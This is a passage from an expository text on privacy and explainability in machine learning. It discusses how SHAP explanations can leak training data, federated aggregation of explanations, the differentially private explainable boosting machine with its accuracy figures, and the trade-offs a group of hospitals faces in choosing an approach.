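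A company can instead leave the model unchanged and add noise to each explanation. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that a person would get a different explanation each time she asked. Repeated answers also weaken the protection, because they can be averaged. If the noise in a SHAP value has a standard deviation of 5 points, the noise in the average of 100 independent answers has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The company could avoid both problems by storing the first answer and repeating it.

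*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) proposes clipping SHAP values to a fixed range and adding noise to them once per client, after training. The fraud model keeps its accuracy, but its predictions remain unprotected. The method also generates the noise from a fixed random seed, so anyone who learned the seed could recreate the noise and subtract it.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried to make explanations of image classifiers reveal less about the training images, but gave no formal guarantee. If a method had adjustable settings, such as the number of steps in integrated gradients, they searched for settings that leaked less. If it had none, they clipped extreme values, set small ones to zero and added noise. With the default settings, an attack using integrated gradients identified 43.5% of the training images in a traffic-sign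 dataset, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With the new settings, it identified 15.9%. Both figures are from the best of 20 random starts, so a typical attack would do worse.

Ben Hmida and colleagues report that leakage fell by 46.5 to 95% across 15 explanation methods, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. However, they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Like max-sensitivity, this measure cannot show whether the altered explanations still describe the model.

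### Checking a pattern without seeing the data

A developer who finds a negative score for asthma in a pneumonia model can look up the asthma patients and see how doctors treated them. In a federation, she has to ask each hospital to do this. If the model is also private, the score might be only noise, and each further query of the records uses up some of the privacy budget.

She may also get conflicting explanations from different hospitals. With the model that adds 0.5 points per year of age, a 60-year-old's age has a SHAP value of −5 at a hospital where the average patient is 70, and +10 at one where the average patient is 40. Both values are correct, because each is measured against that hospital's average patient.

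If the first hospital has 100 patients and the second has 300, we can combine the two values by number of patients:

(100 × (−5) + 300 × 10) / 400 = 6.25

SHAP would give exactly this result if the comparison group were the pooled patients, whose average age is 47.5. The same method works for marginal Shapley values of any model, because they are averages over the comparison patients. It does not generally work for conditional values, because each hospital would have a different share of the matching cases. For a complicated model, each hospital would also need a copy of the 60-year-old's record.

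Differences between sites can be useful. *XAI FL-IDS* (2026), a federated system for detecting network intrusions, calculates SHAP values at each client and again on the server's test data to show where a feature's role varies. But shared explanations are another source of leakage. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) compares each client's explanations with a profile that all clients receive. It also describes an attack that treats a record as probably part of the training data if the model predicts it well and its explanation matches the profile.

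Hospitals may not record the same features. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) estimates overall feature importance when they don't, without filling in the missing values. The method still requires every row to be in one place, but its corrections use only averages and covariances from each site, so a distributed version might be possible.

### The differentially private EBM

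The conflict is much smaller if the model is readable and its training is private from the start. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, changed the training of an EBM, which builds one curve per feature out of many tiny trees, as follows:

1. Divide each feature's range into bins, and add noise to the number of people in each bin. This uses 10% of the privacy budget.
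2. Visit the features in a fixed order. For each one, grow a tiny tree by choosing its split points at random.
3. In each leaf of the tree, add up the model's current errors, add noise to the sum, and divide by the noisy number of people in the leaf.
4. Add a small fraction of the result to the feature's curve, update the errors, and go on to the next feature. Repeat for 300 passes.

Step 2 takes none of the privacy budget because it does not use the data. Other private tree methods use part of their budget to choose questions, whereas this one can use all of it for the values in the leaves. Each person falls into only one leaf per tree, which limits how much anyone can change the sums and so determines how much noise must be added to them.

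With 46 features and 300 passes, the algorithm builds 13,800 trees. Nori and colleagues measure privacy loss on a scale where the total grows with the square root of the number of trees, so the total here is about 117 times the loss from one tree. They set the noise to keep this total within the chosen ε and δ. The user must also supply each feature's minimum and maximum from general knowledge. In practice, it is easy to break this assumption by reading them off the data, which would reveal something about the most extreme patients.

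Large leaves also help because they spread the noise over more people, as large batches do in DP-SGD. A leaf in the private EBM holds about a third of the data on average, while DPBoost, a private version of ordinary boosted trees, splits the data among up to 31 leaves per tree.

The table compares AUCs on new cases. The hospital data contain 14,199 patients.

| Task | EBM, no privacy | Private EBM, ε = 4 | Private EBM, ε = 0.5 | DPBoost, ε = 4 | Private logistic regression, ε = 4 |
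|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.793 | 0.567 | 0.542 |
| Income (Adult) | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.734 | 0.549 |
| Customer churn | 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.716 | 0.615 |
| Card fraud | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.966 | 0.465 | 0.539 |

The private EBM beats the other private models partly because they are weak. Every method ran with default or recommended settings, and logistic regression scored only 0.603 on the income data even without privacy. Comparing the private EBM with an ordinary one is more informative. The private version scores at most 0.034 lower at ε = 4 and at most 0.054 lower at ε = 0.5. The loss can be much larger when the task is to predict a number. On California house prices, the private EBM's typical error at ε = 4 was 43% higher than without privacy.

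### Correcting the curves

At ε = 1, the private EBM's age curve for hospital patients had a dip at 80, which made 80-year-olds look much safer than people of 77 or 82. The dip was almost certainly noise. A doctor can see it and raise the curve there to match the neighbouring ages, or have a program make the smallest changes needed for risk never to fall with age.

These corrections do not weaken the privacy guarantee, because they use only the released curves and bin counts and what the doctor already knows. An outsider with the same curves could make the same changes, so the corrected model cannot reveal anything new about the patients. If the doctor checked the records of the 80-year-olds before deciding, her correction would depend on private data and the guarantee would no longer cover it. The hospital could also explain any number of predictions without further risk to the training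 patients, since each explanation uses only the heights of the curves.

But she will only correct noise that looks wrong. A false rise in risk at 80 might seem plausible and stay in the model. Forcing the curve to rise could also remove a real dip, such as one caused by doctors treating patients over 80 more aggressively.

### Federated curves and rules

A GAM suits federated learning because an average of GAMs is also a GAM. If the curve for age has a height of 0.6 at a given age in a hospital with 100 patients and 1.0 in one with 300, the average weighted by patient numbers is 0.9. A vote among several trees, by contrast, is harder to read than any one of them. *FedNAMs* (2025) applies federated learning to neural additive models, which are GAMs that use a small neural network for each curve.

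Averaging can still produce misleading curves when features are correlated. Suppose one hospital's model gives a heavy patient +0.5 for weight and +0.5 for waist size, and another gives +2.0 and −1.0. Averaging the two models equally gives +1.25 for weight and −0.25 for waist size. The total is still 1.0, but a reader might conclude that a large waist is slightly protective.

Learning rules without pooling data takes more coordination. *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data* (2026) adapts RuleFit, which extracts short rules from decision trees and combines them in a weighted sum. When hospitals built their models separately, they got substantially different rules and features. The federated method produced one shared set of rules, predicted about as well as RuleFit on pooled data, and consistently outperformed a federated random forest. It requires all hospitals to record the same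 features.

A shared curve or rule can reveal private information even if the records never leave the sites that hold them. If only one patient in the federation had a certain diagnosis, the model's score for that diagnosis may depend largely on her outcome, and anyone with access to a readable model can see that score.

### The choice facing a group of hospitals

Suppose several hospitals want an accurate model that doctors can read, with a guarantee for every patient. Each option gives something up:

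| Option | What the hospitals give up |
|---|---|
| Federated neural network | Readability and a formal guarantee |
| Federated neural network with differential privacy | Readability and some accuracy |
| Federated GAM or rules | A formal guarantee and perhaps a little accuracy |
| Private EBM on pooled records | Local storage and some accuracy |
| Private EBM from each hospital's sums | Some accuracy and a tested method |

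The first option has the most evidence. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) describes a small neural network trained across 25 centres and adapted to each one. It outperformed local training at 24 of them and did about as well as a model trained on pooled data, which had an AUC of 0.872. If the task resembles most of those in TabArena, an EBM would come close to that accuracy, so the hospitals should try one before giving up readability.

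The last option comes closest to what they want. The private EBM uses patients' records only to calculate counts and sums of errors, which each hospital could do for itself. Secure aggregation could add up the hospitals' figures, with enough noise included that nobody sees the exact total. Apart from rounding, the result would be the same as training a private EBM on the pooled records. But Nori and colleagues trained theirs on data in one place, and a distributed version would need an exchange for every tree, or 13,800 exchanges for a model with 46 features. That is a lot of traffic, though a few permanently connected hospitals could handle it much more easily than phones could.

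The hospitals would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up. With about 14,000 patients, moving from no privacy to ε = 4 lowered AUC by 0.012, and moving to ε = 0.5 lowered it by 0.054. A group with a few hundred patients would probably lose far more, because the same noise would be averaged over fewer people.
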